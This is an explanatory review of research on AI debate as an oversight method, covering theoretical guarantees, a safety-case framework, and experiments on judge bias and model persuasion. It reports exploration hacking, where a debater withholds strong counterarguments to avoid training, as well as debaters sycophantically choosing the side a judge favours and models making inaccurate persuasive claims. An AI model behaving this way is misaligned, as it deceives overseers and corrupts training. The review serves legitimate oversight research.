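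With d levels of subclaims, Bob catches a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ^d, whatever Alice does. For ρ = 4 and three levels, this minimum is 1 in 64 per run, so about 190 runs give a 95% chance of catching her. With 99 subclaims at each step, checking everything would mean checking nearly a million final claims. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better if it can only query human judgement and has no information about how that judgement works.

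Following the rules honestly and correctly is a dominant strategy for both players, meaning it is the best choice whatever the opponent does. Prover-estimator debate offers only a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then finds the best response to it. The new guarantee also applies to each question separately, so the errors cannot all fall on one topic.

Bob now needs very little skill, because he doesn't have to know which subclaims are false or persuade anyone. For a rule as simple as a majority vote, an ordinary computer program could do his job. This largely eliminates skill gaps linked to position on Bob's side.

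Alice can still lose with a true answer. She is guaranteed to win only if she can find a sufficiently stable way to break the answer down and can answer every subclaim correctly. Suppose the additive is harmful, and that when Alice argues this she offers a fragile argument or gets a subclaim wrong in 1% of runs. If these mistakes are independent, her chance of getting through all 190 runs without one is only about 15%.

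The problem gets worse if Alice slips in more than 1 run in 64. A skilfully defended false answer of "safe" can survive 63 runs out of 64, so it would then earn more reward than the truth in single runs, and training on those runs would push Alice towards the lie. Li and colleagues' theorem still holds because honest and correct play remains the best strategy, but the model can't carry out that strategy when the answer is "harmful".

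Another approach drops the second debater. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops protocols in which the judge questions a single AI. These protocols work for certain kinds of computation, including some that tolerate errors in a small fraction of human judgements. Removing Bob eliminates the risk that he fails to object, but the remaining AI must still be able to make the case for whichever answer is correct.

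### What a persistent gap would mean for a safety case

For any of these guarantees to be useful, training has to produce debaters that play the way the proofs require. Buhl and colleagues set out what a developer would need to show in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Their hypothetical system does AI research inside an AI company and could sabotage it, for example by producing false results. The developer trains it with a protocol such as prover-estimator debate and has to defend four claims:

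1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium, where neither debater could gain much by changing its policy.
2. In any such equilibrium, the system is wrong in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate low while the system is in use.
4. Errors at that rate cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

A persistent gap in skill between positions would be evidence that training has not reached a global equilibrium. A debater that could win more often by arguing "harmful" as well as it argues "safe" could still increase its reward. Training may have settled at a local equilibrium, where small changes no longer help. If the model cannot argue "harmful" any better, the debaters might be at equilibrium, but the proof's assumptions about what Alice can do would fail.

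Buhl and colleagues worry most about exploration hacking, though they admit that ranking it first is "mostly a hunch". In exploration hacking, a model avoids trying certain highly rewarded strategies so that training won't reinforce them. One of their examples is a debater that withholds good counterarguments because it doesn't want humans to know about them. If it did this on only one side of a question, the result would look just like a position-linked gap. A gap could also arise without that motive, since training cannot reward strong arguments for "harmful" if the model never produces any.

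The safety case therefore requires exploration guarantees, meaning evidence that the debaters are not passing up large rewards. Nobody yet knows how to get robust guarantees. One of its proposals is to freeze Alice, keep training Bob, and treat it as a good sign if Alice's reward barely falls. This test might miss a skill gap linked to position. If the gap affects only a few questions, the average reward will hardly move, and if Bob is the reluctant debater, further training may not make him try the missing arguments.

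Continued training might not help either, because it uses the same debates and rewards. The claim that the company can tolerate the remaining errors also becomes harder to defend. Buhl and colleagues cautiously assume that every error is as harmful as possible, but they estimate the number of errors from an overall rate. At a rate of 1%, a project with 1,000 actions would contain about 10 errors. If the errors cluster on a topic where the model is bad at criticising one side, and the rate there is 30%, a project of the same size on that topic would contain about 300.

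Buhl and colleagues restrict their system to conceptual and empirical questions about AI research and exclude value judgements. Skill gaps between factual positions would therefore fall within the scope of their argument, but most gaps between political or moral stances would not. The safety case also assumes that the human judgements at the end of each debate contain no large systematic errors. Judges who lean toward one position could violate that assumption even if both debaters played perfectly, and Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be among the hardest parts to secure.

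## Do models argue better for positions they already hold?

Models win more debates when they argue for positions they already hold, at least when another language model is the judge. It is much less clear that they win because they argue better. In 2025, Carro and colleagues ran the most direct test, with four models debating questions that have no correct answer. Every model had a higher Elo rating when its position matched its prior belief, meaning the answer it gave consistently to a direct question. But the judge may have shared those beliefs, and many questions had one side that was much easier to defend.

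### Measuring a model's beliefs

In most debate experiments, a debater counts as lying if it defends the incorrect answer. Carro and colleagues point out that lying also requires believing the claim is false. A model that sincerely believes a wrong answer may defend it without reluctance, and an experiment that records only which answer is correct would miss this. They therefore used subjective questions, mostly moral dilemmas adapted from the MoralChoice collection, along with some predictions and matters of opinion.

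Researchers asked o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash 300 questions, and each model had to take a clear position in 50 words or fewer. They then reworded the questions, asked again, and kept only the 145 on which the answers stayed consistent.

As a further check, they asked each model the same question six times and calculated the entropy of its answers. This measure is 0 if a model always gives the same answer, and about 1.10 if its replies split evenly between the two positions and a refusal to choose. The averages ran from 0.011 for Claude Sonnet 4 to 0.021 for o3, so the models hardly ever changed their minds. (The exception was a question on which o3 reached 1.01, which is close to random.)

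Consistent answers are only indirect evidence of belief, and the researchers call their method "relatively weak". The filter also removed more than half of the questions, including any that the models answered inconsistently, so the results describe positions that the models hold firmly. The gap could well be smaller on questions where a model has only a slight preference.

### What happened in the debates

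The models debated each of the 145 questions 12 times in sequential form and 12 times in simultaneous form. Each of the six possible pairs debated a question twice in each form, swapping sides the second time. Claude 3.5 Haiku judged all the debates.

| Debater | Elo rating, sequential | Elo rating, simultaneous |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 107.6 | 110.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.0 | 12.9 |
| GPT-4o | −59.8 | −35.3 |
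| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −53.8 | −88.3 |

Carro and colleagues then treated each model as two debaters, one arguing for its prior belief and one arguing against it, and recalculated the ratings. In both formats, all four models did better when arguing for their beliefs.

In sequential debates, the difference was fairly small for o3 and Gemini and much larger for GPT-4o. Claude Sonnet 4 was about as good as o3 when both argued for what they believed, even though its overall rating was about 100 points lower. If the overall rating is roughly the average of the two split ratings, Claude must have been about 200 points worse than o3 when both argued against their beliefs. That gap is as large as the one between GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo in Khan and colleagues' tournament.

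The result was similar in consultancy. Consultants persuaded the judge more often when they argued for what they believed, whether they or the experimenters chose the position. So the effect doesn't depend on having an opponent.

Speaking order also strongly affected who won the sequential debates. Each pair of models met 290 times, and each model opened some debates and spoke second in others, so an unbiased judge would have given the second speaker about 145 wins. In every pairing except o3 against Gemini, five of the six, the second speaker won far more often than chance would allow. Speaking order can't explain the advantage of arguing for one's beliefs, though, because that advantage also appeared in simultaneous debates.

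### Choosing the side the judge seems to favour

Before each debate, the first debater chose which position to defend, and the other debater had to take the opposite one. The researchers gave the first debater a description of the judge, whose views were written to conflict with the model's prior belief.

When given a description of the judge, all four models often abandoned their beliefs and chose the position the judge seemed to favour. They rarely did so without one. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini switched more often in consultancy, while the two OpenAI models switched more often in debate. Carro and colleagues interpret the switching as sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear, used as a strategy for winning.

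The original proposal let debaters choose their own answers so that nobody had to lie, but free choice does not guarantee sincerity. If the debaters know the judge's opinions, they may both choose to defend whatever the judge already thinks.

The personas may also have affected the main result. The debaters' instructions described the judge's persona, but the judge's published instructions don't mention one. If the judge never received a persona, the debaters were tailoring their arguments to traits it hadn't been given. Debaters arguing against the model's belief may then have relied on the judge's sympathy, while those arguing for it had to persuade a supposed sceptic. A judge without a persona might find the second kind of argument more convincing for reasons unrelated to sincerity. Nobody has tested this, though it would only require rerunning the debates without personas.

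### How better-rated arguments can lose

One 2025 result seems to contradict the others. Carro and colleagues took single arguments from the debates and showed them in pairs to GPT-5-chat. In each pair, the same model had written one argument for its prior belief and one against it. GPT-5-chat did not know who had written them or what the writer believed. It judged which argument was more relevant to the topic, which was clearer, which had better evidence, and which focused less on attacking the opponent.

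On relevance, clarity and evidence, GPT-5-chat preferred the arguments that models made against their own beliefs. All three preferences were significant at p < 0.0001 in the sequential debates. These arguments cited more evidence, gave more examples and were more aggressive, with more time spent attacking than when models argued for their beliefs.

So the models lost more often on the side where their arguments looked better individually. The researchers suggest an analogy with human liars, who have to work harder and often tell longer, more elaborate stories that can look like good arguments. But they say it is unclear how far this applies to AI systems.

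A simpler explanation is that the harder position takes more work to defend. In one of the questions, a client asks a personal trainer about certifications, and the debaters argue over whether the trainer should exaggerate them. The debater for honesty can make its case in two sentences, while the debater for exaggeration has to give examples, anticipate objections and attack the opposing argument, and may still lose.

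The two judges also had different tasks. GPT-5-chat compared the quality of individual arguments. Claude 3.5 Haiku read entire debates and had to decide which position was right, so it could find one side clearer and better supported yet still vote against it. A single unanswered objection can also decide a debate, and comparing arguments in isolation would not reveal it.

These questions have no correct answer, so the strength of the case replaces the truth advantage in the log-odds formula. Suppose the strength of the case and the judge's lean together favour honesty by 1.8, and the model argues better for exaggeration by 0.4. Honesty still has a net advantage of 1.4 and wins about 80% of the time. An experimenter who looked only at win rates would wrongly conclude that the model argues better for honesty.

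The ratings make it harder to treat the Elo difference as a difference in skill. They do not prove that models argue better against their beliefs, because clear and relevant arguments are not necessarily persuasive, and nobody checked whether the extra evidence was accurate.

### The debater's skill or the judge's opinion?

Carro and colleagues take their results as support for the central claim behind debate, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If models are less persuasive when they argue for something they don't believe, honest debaters have an advantage, and training with debate should reward honesty.

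This goes further than the results allow. The experiment measured an advantage for sincerity, which also helps a debater that sincerely believes something false. It could not measure judge accuracy or a truth advantage because the questions had no correct answers. The effect also appeared in consultancy, where nobody refutes anything, so it is not specifically about the difficulty of refuting lies.

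A competing explanation is that the judge simply agreed with the debaters' beliefs. Some of the best evidence for this comes from the same experiment. Across repeated debates on the same question, the judge picked the same position 85.9% of the time in sequential debates and 84.5% in simultaneous ones, compared with 77.7% in consultancy.

Even a judge who flipped a coin would favour one position slightly on most questions, so these percentages need a baseline. Coin flips would give an average agreement of about 61% for the 12 judgements per question in sequential debates, about 58% for the 24 in simultaneous debates, and about 64% for the 8 in consultancy. The judge's agreement was well above all three baselines.

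When the debaters swapped sides, the judge still mostly voted for the same position. If only the debaters' general ability mattered, the stronger debater would have won with either position, and the verdicts on each question would have split evenly. For comparison, even in the most one-sided pairing, o3 beat Gemini in only 76% of sequential debates. The researchers infer that the judge's prior beliefs "played a substantial role in their decisions", but they did not measure those beliefs.

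A difference in the strength of the two cases could produce the same pattern. Besides the personal trainer, the questions include a judge deciding whether to accept a bribe, and a shopper deciding whether to amuse friends by mocking the height of a stranger who can't reach a shelf. These questions are subjective in that no experiment could settle them, but few people would call the two sides evenly balanced. A debater assigned to defend accepting the bribe has the weaker case, regardless of what it believes.

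The four debaters probably agreed with each other on most questions too. Carro and colleagues sorted the questions by the moral norm that the models put first, such as not deceiving people or not breaking the law, and the categories apply to all four models together. If four models from three companies think the trainer should be honest, the judge, a fifth model from one of those companies, probably does too. The position the debater believes, the position the judge believes and the position with the better case would then nearly always be the same, and no analysis of the results could separate them.

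Some models do seem to be worse than others at arguing for positions they don't hold. If the judge's lean and the strength of the case fully explained the advantage of arguing for one's own belief, and all four models had the same beliefs, each model should gain the same number of Elo points from doing so. In sequential debates, the gains were very different, with Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o losing much more than o3 when they argued against their beliefs. The pattern is not very stable, however. Gemini's gap was small in sequential debates, but in simultaneous ones its rating fell sharply when it argued against its beliefs.

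### How strongly a judge's beliefs can count

Other experiments show that a language model's beliefs can strongly affect its verdicts. In *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models to rate how persuasive arguments were from 1 to 7. They also tested debates, but their evidence is mostly about rating persuasion.

Some of the arguments were single sentences with no support. One model gave the claim that drinking bleach can cure COVID-19 a score of 1. When Zahraei and colleagues changed "can" to "cannot", the model gave it a 6 and praised its reliance on evidence, although the sentence cited none. Human raters gave both versions a 1. Telling the models to judge only the rhetoric, regardless of whether they agreed, did not remove the bias. In 88% of the failures the researchers analysed, the model noted that the argument lacked evidence but still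 gave it a high score.

In the debate test, both sides had speeches with the same structure, so that neither could be better argued. The side defending the true claim still got higher scores. On claims about harmful stereotypes, the difference was 2.22 points with Gemma-2-9b as the judge and 2.05 with GPT-4o-mini, but only 0.36 with OLMo-3-7B. Asking OLMo to explain its reasoning raised the difference to 2.86.

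To test whether these judges were simply favoring true claims, Zahraei and colleagues invented a person, Dr. Soriel Anvik, and trained copies of OLMo on made-up documents about him. After training on 1,002 flattering documents, the model rated unsupported praise of Anvik about 1.2 points higher on average, and well-argued criticism of him about 1.1 points lower. Training another copy on 836 critical documents had the opposite effect. Because there are no facts about Anvik, the changes must come from beliefs the model learned in training.

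The bias also grew during direct preference optimization, a stage of training in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. In one family of models, the average bias on misinformation rose from 2.44 to 3.29 points during this stage. Developers often train debaters and judges in similar ways, so both may acquire the same beliefs.

The judge in the 2025 debates was not one of the models Zahraei and colleagues describe, so its bias may differ in size. For more direct evidence, a 2026 follow-up experiment by Carro and colleagues told some AI judges to start from a correct view of a scientific topic and others to start from an incorrect one. Both groups read the same debates. Afterward, Claude Sonnet 4 was 93% accurate when it had started from the correct view and 8% accurate when it had started from the incorrect one.

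Debate moved both groups slightly further toward the views they started with. Before the judges read anything, the figures were 91% and 13%. Consultancy moved them by a larger amount in the opposite direction, to 75% and 21%. Judges in consultancy sometimes heard only the case against their initial view, whereas debate always included a speaker arguing for it.

These beliefs were artificial because they were assigned in the judges' instructions. The judges were told to answer from the assigned perspective but also to change their minds if the debate gave them strong enough reasons, and a model may resolve that conflict by staying in character. The results also varied by model. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 4% to 20% when it started with the wrong view, while GPT-5.2 fell from 17% to 6%. Even so, when the same transcripts lead to 93% accuracy in one group and 8% in the other, a win rate under a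 single judge is weak evidence of how well either side argued.

Judges and debaters from different companies can still share beliefs. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that AI judges tended to give higher scores to models that behaved more like them. The average correlation was 0.84, and the relationship remained after controlling for the models' accuracy. The effect was larger for judges with fewer than 32 billion parameters. The judges were evaluating ordinary answers, not debates, but the result suggests that picking a judge from another developer may not be enough to get an independent opinion.

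### A model trying to persuade itself

A judge that is another copy of the debaters shares their beliefs by design. *Bias in the Mirror* (Rennard, Xypolopoulos and Vazirgiannis, 2025) used this set-up to test how firmly models hold their opinions. Two copies of a model argued for and against a statement, and a third copy rated its agreement from −10 to 10 before and after reading the debate. The study therefore measured how much the third copy's opinion changed, not which side it thought had won.

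The statements came from the Political Compass, a popular quiz about political views, plus some misinformation and nonsense, such as the claim that drawing circles is healthier than drawing triangles. Each statement had five debates, with two turns per side. Rennard and colleagues also ran "biased" debates, in which they told the copy defending the model's original opinion to debate poorly. That copy gave vague, hesitant or illogical arguments while its opponent argued normally.

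| Model | Average shift after an ordinary debate | Average shift when the model's own side argued badly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.49 | 3.39 |
| Mistral Large | 1.85 | 4.79 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.99 | 3.92 |
| Llama 70B | 3.45 | 3.60 |
| Llama 7B | 8.82 | 8.91 |
| Qwen2 72B | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| Qwen1.5 110B | 1.72 | 2.57 |
| Jais 13B | 5.56 | 4.78 |

Some movement would have happened without a debate, since rewording the statement alone moved GPT-4 by 1.09 points and Mistral Large by 0.50. These figures are supposed to be averages over all topics, but for every model except Jais they are identical to the figures for politics alone. The results for other topics are quite different, so at least one set of figures is probably wrong.

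With that caveat, a large skill gap in the staged debates sometimes changed a model's opinion, but often didn't. Mistral Large moved 2.9 points further when its own side argued badly. The two Llama models hardly reacted to the difference, and Qwen2 72B barely moved in either case. If a judge like Qwen2 kept voting for its original opinion, that would be very weak evidence that the debater on that side had argued well.

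Ordinary debates often strengthened the model's original opinion. In one example, a model that began at 8 on whether same-sex couples should be able to adopt ended at 10. The copy arguing for adoption may have made a better case than the copy arguing against it, or the third copy may have been receptive to that case because it already agreed. The design can't distinguish these explanations, and the final question made them harder to separate by reminding the model of its original answer.

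Speaking order may also explain some of the shifts. In the published prompts, the copy that disagrees with the statement always speaks first and the copy that agrees always speaks last, and the judge in the 2025 experiment strongly favoured second speakers. Order could even account for part of the very large shifts in the smaller Llama model, but Rennard and colleagues did not test this by reversing it.

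They also showed debates written by GPT-4 to 20 people, who generally changed their views less than the models did, except on misinformation and nonsense. None of them changed their rating of the statement about abortion. The researchers left out the biased debates because the staged weakness was too obvious to have much effect on people.

### When debaters and judge make the same mistake

An advantage affects the accuracy of a single verdict equally whether it comes from the debaters' skill or the judge's lean. In the earlier example, the truth advantage was 0.85, and the debaters had an advantage of 0.6 when arguing for the answer they believed. Suppose the judge also leans towards that answer by 0.6. When the belief is correct, the three values add up to 2.05 and the judge is right 89% of the time. When it is incorrect, both 0.6 values are subtracted from 0.85, which gives −0.35, and the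 judge is right 41% of the time.

If a developer trained the debaters to argue both sides equally well, accuracy on the questions where the belief is wrong would rise only to 56%, because the judge would still lean toward that belief. Keeping the original debaters but using a neutral judge would also give 56%. Getting back to 70% would require both changes. A developer who had measured only win rates would not know how much of the problem came from the debaters and how much from the judge. Varying the debaters' beliefs and the judge's beliefs separately would show this.

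Adding more judges doesn't help much if they all share the mistake. In a 2026 experiment, Carro and colleagues had panels of AI judges discuss a debate after reading it. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, outnumbered judges who started with the correct view abandoned it 26% of the time, while those who started with the wrong view switched to the correct one 18% of the time. The researchers say this could challenge the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie, although the judges may have held some assigned beliefs more firmly than others. Panels that mixed models and personas showed the opposite pattern. With seven judges, outnumbered judges who started with the wrong view corrected themselves 28% of the time, while those who started with the correct view abandoned it 11% of the time.

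## Are models more persuasive to people on some political and moral stances?

In at least one experiment, a model was more persuasive when it argued one side of an issue than the other. *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-4o moved opinions further when it argued that feminism has not gone far enough than when it argued that it has gone too far. GPT-4o also argued the two stances differently. The evidence from elections is more mixed. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) found that models supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than models supporting the other side, but were about as persuasive.

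Both studies test persuasion, with one AI talking to one person and nobody arguing the other side. The listeners were people, so shared training between judge and debaters cannot explain the results, as it might in the 2025 debates by Carro and colleagues. But people have leanings of their own, and neither study removes the effect of those leanings.

### A spoken conversation about feminism

Frantzi and colleagues asked 616 people in the UK whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough, on an 11-point scale from 0 ("not far enough") to 10 ("too far"). Three randomly chosen groups then spoke aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes. A control group instead recorded a short statement of their own views. Everyone then answered the question again.

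The three AI groups differed only in the model's instructions, which gave it one of the two stances or none. The instructions asked the model to "maintain your stance, if tenable", keep its replies short, and keep the conversation going, but did not tell it to persuade anyone.

| Stance given to the model | People | Change in opinion, compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Not far enough | 151 | 0.96 points toward "not far enough" |
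| Too far | 137 | 0.38 points toward "too far" |
| None | 164 | 0.37 points toward "not far enough" |

All three changes were statistically significant. The standard errors suggest that the 0.58-point difference between the two assigned stances is unlikely to be due to chance. The average starting answer was 4.70, so people had about equal room to move in either direction.

When the model argued "not far enough" or had no assigned stance, it had a larger effect on people who initially disagreed with it. There was no clear sign of this pattern when it argued "too far".

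The audience may have contributed to the difference. Labour supporters made up 49% of the sample, compared with 34.5% of voters at the 2024 election. Some participants may also have been reluctant to tell researchers that feminism had gone too far, and Frantzi and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully rule this out. In a debate, both effects would count as judge lean.

### How the model argued each stance

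The transcripts are better evidence of a difference in skill because they record what the model did, not just how listeners reacted. Frantzi and colleagues had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, identify the techniques GPT-4o used in all 452 conversations. On 19 test transcripts, Gemini agreed with a human coder about 92% of the time.

| What the model did | Arguing "not far enough" | Arguing "too far" |
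|---|---|---|
| Brought in new evidence or examples | 98% | 88% |
| Hedged | at most 66% | 89% |
| Pivoted to a related topic to avoid a point | at most 27% | 55% |
| Engaged with the user's reasons, if the user agreed with it | 95.0% | 91.7% |
| Engaged with the user's reasons, if the user disagreed with it | 82.7% | 24.5% |

The last row shows the largest difference and is the closest to what a debater has to do. GPT-4o engaged with almost everyone who already thought feminism had gone too far. When it had to defend that stance to someone who disagreed, it avoided the person's reasons about three quarters of the time. A debater that did this would leave most of its opponent's case unanswered. Some of the wrong verdicts in Khan and colleagues' debates came from this kind of failure.

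The evidence row is less informative because a conversation counted if the model brought in at least one new fact or example, so the percentages do not measure how much evidence it gave or how good it was. With no assigned stance, GPT-4o used evidence in only 73% of conversations, yet it moved opinions about as far as it did when arguing "too far". The researchers randomly assigned the stances but not the techniques, so we cannot tell whether hedging or pivoting made the model less persuasive.

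Frantzi and colleagues also found that praise, evidence and reframing tended to occur together when the model argued "not far enough", with correlations between 0.57 and 0.66, which they interpret as a sign of integrated argument. But nearly all of these conversations contained all three techniques, so the correlations depend on the few that didn't. For example, if three of the 151 conversations lacked evidence and three lacked reframing, two of them the same conversations, the correlation between evidence and reframing would be 0.66.

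Users rated the two stances about equally persuasive, even though one moved them more than twice as far as the other. Users who heard the model argue "too far" felt less in agreement with it and came away with less positive feelings than those who talked to a model with no stance, but the two groups' ratings of how persuasive the conversation was did not differ significantly. Across all three groups, only 18% of users thought the AI had opposed their view.

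The ratings may partly reflect how agreeable the model was. Gemini classified GPT-4o as sycophantic in at least 87% of conversations in every group, because it flattered users or softened its disagreement until their view went unchallenged. Users rated sycophantic conversations 1.7 points more persuasive on a scale from 0 to 10, but sycophancy did not predict how far their opinions moved. The study could easily have missed a modest effect, since so few conversations were free of sycophancy. Asking human judges whether both sides of a debate argued equally well would therefore be a poor test of whether a model argues some positions more skillfully than others.

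Two features of the experiment make it hard to say how large such a gap would be. The first is the phrase "if tenable". It gave GPT-4o permission to retreat from a stance it could not defend, and the model may have used that permission more often for "too far". Debaters usually have to defend their position whatever they think of it. Repeating the conversations without those two words would show how much of the difference comes from willingness to argue and how much from ability. (Outright refusal to argue a side is a more extreme version of the same problem.)

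The second possible explanation is the strength of the case. Frantzi and colleagues point out that there may be fewer coherent and widely accepted arguments that feminism has gone too far. If so, even a perfectly even-handed advocate would persuade fewer people of it. The low rate of engagement with opponents is harder to explain this way. An advocate with a weak case can still address what the other person has said, although one with no good reply has an obvious reason to change the subject.

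The study also covers only one topic and one model, which OpenAI has since retired, and it measured opinions only right after the conversation. The result might be different for a topic on which GPT-4o leaned the other way, or on which people in the UK felt less social pressure.

### Default lean and advocacy skill

A model's default lean is the side it tends to favour when it isn't assigned one. Its advocacy skill is how well it argues an assigned side. Debate depends mainly on advocacy skill, but much of the public discussion of biased chatbots is about default lean.

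In June 2026, *The Washington Post* tested whether chatbots' answers to political questions gave left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments, or both. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, Claude Opus 4.8 gave only the left-leaning side 43% of the time and both sides 57% of the time. Grok 4.3 gave more right-leaning answers than any other model tested, but it still gave exclusively left-leaning ones more often. Even Arya, which the social media platform Gab promotes as built on "conservative principles", gave left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones. Business Today's *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (2026) reports that ChatGPT often gave left-leaning arguments, while Gemini overwhelmingly presented both sides.

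These results do not show how well Claude would argue an assigned conservative position, or whether Gemini makes an equally good case for each side when it presents both. A model can argue well for a position it does not hold. In Carro and colleagues' sequential debates, o3 did only slightly worse when arguing against its own beliefs. Political quizzes, such as those that Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes giving to seven chatbots, have the same limitation. Audits of political even-handedness come closer to measuring skill when they ask a model to make the case for each side and compare the results.

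A model's default lean can still affect how it argues an assigned side. Frantzi and colleagues tested GPT-4o with and without an assigned stance. With no stance, it moved people 0.37 points toward "not far enough". Compared with that default, telling it to support "not far enough" moved people a further 0.59 points in that direction, and telling it to support "too far" moved them 0.75 points in the other.

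Measured this way, GPT-4o was about equally easy to steer in either direction, and if anything slightly easier to steer toward "too far". The results are roughly what we would expect if the default lean carried over into every conversation, adding to the effect of one stance and subtracting from that of the other. The lean could have carried over through the hedging and the unanswered objections.

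The comparison with the control group is more relevant to debate, because a judge responds to what the debater says, not to how far the instructions moved the debater from its usual behavior. If a judge heard both advocates and their effects were additive, the judge would end up 0.58 points closer to "not far enough". The effects may not combine this way in real debates, because each side can respond to the other.

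A model that leans one way by default can still move people the other way. Researchers at the University of Washington had Democrats and Republicans make political decisions with help from a standard, liberal-biased or conservative-biased version of ChatGPT. In both parties, people who talked to a biased version were more likely to lean in the direction of its bias than people who used the standard version.

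A model's persuasiveness also depends on which way people think it leans. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had GPT-4.1 discuss an economic misconception with each of 2,144 Americans who held one. Some of them first read a short message saying that the model was biased against their party. This message reduced the correction by 28%, although the model was the same. So if a model persuades people less on one side of an issue, its reputation could be part of the reason. Two copies of a model in a debate have the same reputation, but a judge who thinks the model is left-wing might still discount the left-wing argument more.

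### Advocates for candidates in three elections

The experiments by Lin and colleagues were larger and covered more topics. Before the 2024 US presidential election, 2,306 people each chatted with an AI that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The researchers ran similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada, with 1,530 people, and in Poland, with 2,118. They also asked roughly 500 people in Massachusetts about a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs.

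In the US experiment, each person exchanged three rounds of messages with the AI. The AI was instructed to be respectful, stick to facts and tailor its arguments to the person's political preferences (Vargiu and Nai, 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*). Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

Lin and colleagues then had another AI with access to the web score the accuracy of each message from 0 to 100. In all three countries, messages supporting the right-leaning candidate got lower scores:

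| Election | Accuracy gap, in points | Effect of the AI supporting the right-leaning candidate | Effect of the AI supporting the other candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 22.5 | 1.41 (Trump) | 2.13 (Harris) |
| Canada | 2.2 | 5.15 (Poilievre) | 4.55 (Carney) |
| Poland | 6.3 | 5.17 (Nawrocki) | 5.24 (Trzaskowski) |

The US effects are changes in the percentage of people who said they would vote for the candidate. The Canadian and Polish effects are changes in preference between the two candidates on a 100-point scale, so they can't be compared directly with the US effects. The Canadian and Polish figures come from the versions of those experiments in which the AI could use facts freely.

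The US accuracy gap was by far the largest. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that right-leaning advocates made more inaccurate claims, "in particular the pro-Trump model". On the psychedelics measure, the AIs arguing for and against legalisation did not differ significantly in accuracy.

Most of the US gap came from the early messages. The researchers' regression implies that the first pro-Trump message scored about 53 on average and the first pro-Harris message about 88, while the fourth messages scored about 83 and 92. Measuring only opening statements would therefore show a much larger gap than measuring whole conversations.

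The gap also appeared in other AI systems. Lin and colleagues had 12 other models, including versions of Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek, Gemini and Grok, write first messages using the instructions for 400 of the US conversations. Across these models, pro-Trump messages scored about 49 points lower than pro-Harris ones. All 12 models are now old, so the size of the gap may be quite different today.

These scores depend on the AI that did the fact-checking, which the researchers tested in two ways. First, they had a related model rate 207 news articles that professional fact-checkers had already assessed. Its ratings correlated with the professionals' average at 0.79, compared with 0.62 among the professionals themselves. Second, they showed 80 of the AI's accuracy evaluations to a group with similar numbers of Democrats and Republicans. On average, the group agreed with each one. The second test is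 weaker evidence because people saw the AI's reasoning before deciding whether they agreed.

I would treat the scores as measuring something slightly broader than accuracy.

One pro-Trump message about school choice scored 20 out of 100, partly because it left out criticisms of the policy. A message praising Trump's integrity and another praising Harris's transparency both scored 0, largely for being subjective or biased. In the peer review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, one referee asked whether claims about a candidate's competence were checkable factual claims. If the fact-checker penalised one-sided praise more heavily for one candidate, some of the gap would come from the scoring.

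Even if the scores are right, the gap could have several causes. Vargiu and Nai suggest that persuasion by AI can exploit "imbalances in what the models 'know'". A model may have learned fewer accurate points in a candidate's favour, or fewer may exist. But accurate pro-Trump arguments did exist. An explanation of a proposed tax on unrealised capital gains scored 95, and a description of Trump's defiance after being attacked scored 80. A more skilful advocate might have used more material like this.

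### Did less accurate advocates persuade less?

There is little sign that the AIs were more persuasive for one candidate than for the other. In Canada and Poland, the two advocates had almost the same effect. In the US, the pro-Harris AI gained slightly more votes for its candidate than the pro-Trump AI did, but the 0.7-point difference could easily be due to chance. Each AI also made its own candidate's supporters more likely to vote, by 2.4 points for Harris and 2.6 for Trump.

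These comparisons are not precise enough to rule out a gap. The confidence intervals are consistent with the right-leaning advocate being about 2 points less persuasive in Canada and about 3.5 points less in Poland, where the measured effects were only about 5 points. Each candidate also had a different record and different supporters, so equal effects do not prove equal skill. A model could argue less well for one candidate and still have the same effect if that candidate's case appealed more to the people it was talking to.

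Accuracy doesn't seem to predict persuasion more generally either. A referee for the study noted that the two were not correlated. Vargiu and Nai also describe a separate experiment with nearly 77,000 people and 19 models, in which the models that gave the most information were the most convincing but also made the most errors. Rand, who worked on both studies, told Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that "it's not like lies are more compelling than truth". Making many factual claims seems to help, and some of the extra claims are false.

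Factual claims made the AI more persuasive, whether or not they were all true. When Lin and colleagues told the AI to avoid facts and evidence, its effect in Canada fell to 2.0 points for Carney and 2.5 for Poilievre. In Poland, it fell to 1.9 points for Trzaskowski and 0.4 for Nawrocki. The pro-Nawrocki AI moved Nawrocki's own supporters 3.3 points towards his opponent. The model may have had few arguments for Nawrocki that didn't rely on facts, but the difference between the two Polish candidates could also be due to chance.

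The psychedelics experiment shows the reverse, a difference in persuasion without a difference in accuracy. Compared with control groups, the AI moved strong opponents of the measure 14.8 points towards voting yes, but moved strong supporters only 5.6 points towards voting no. The model may have argued better for legalisation, but the supporters may also have held their views more firmly, or the case for legalisation may have been stronger. The estimates are rough because they rest on only 99 strong opponents and 209 strong supporters.

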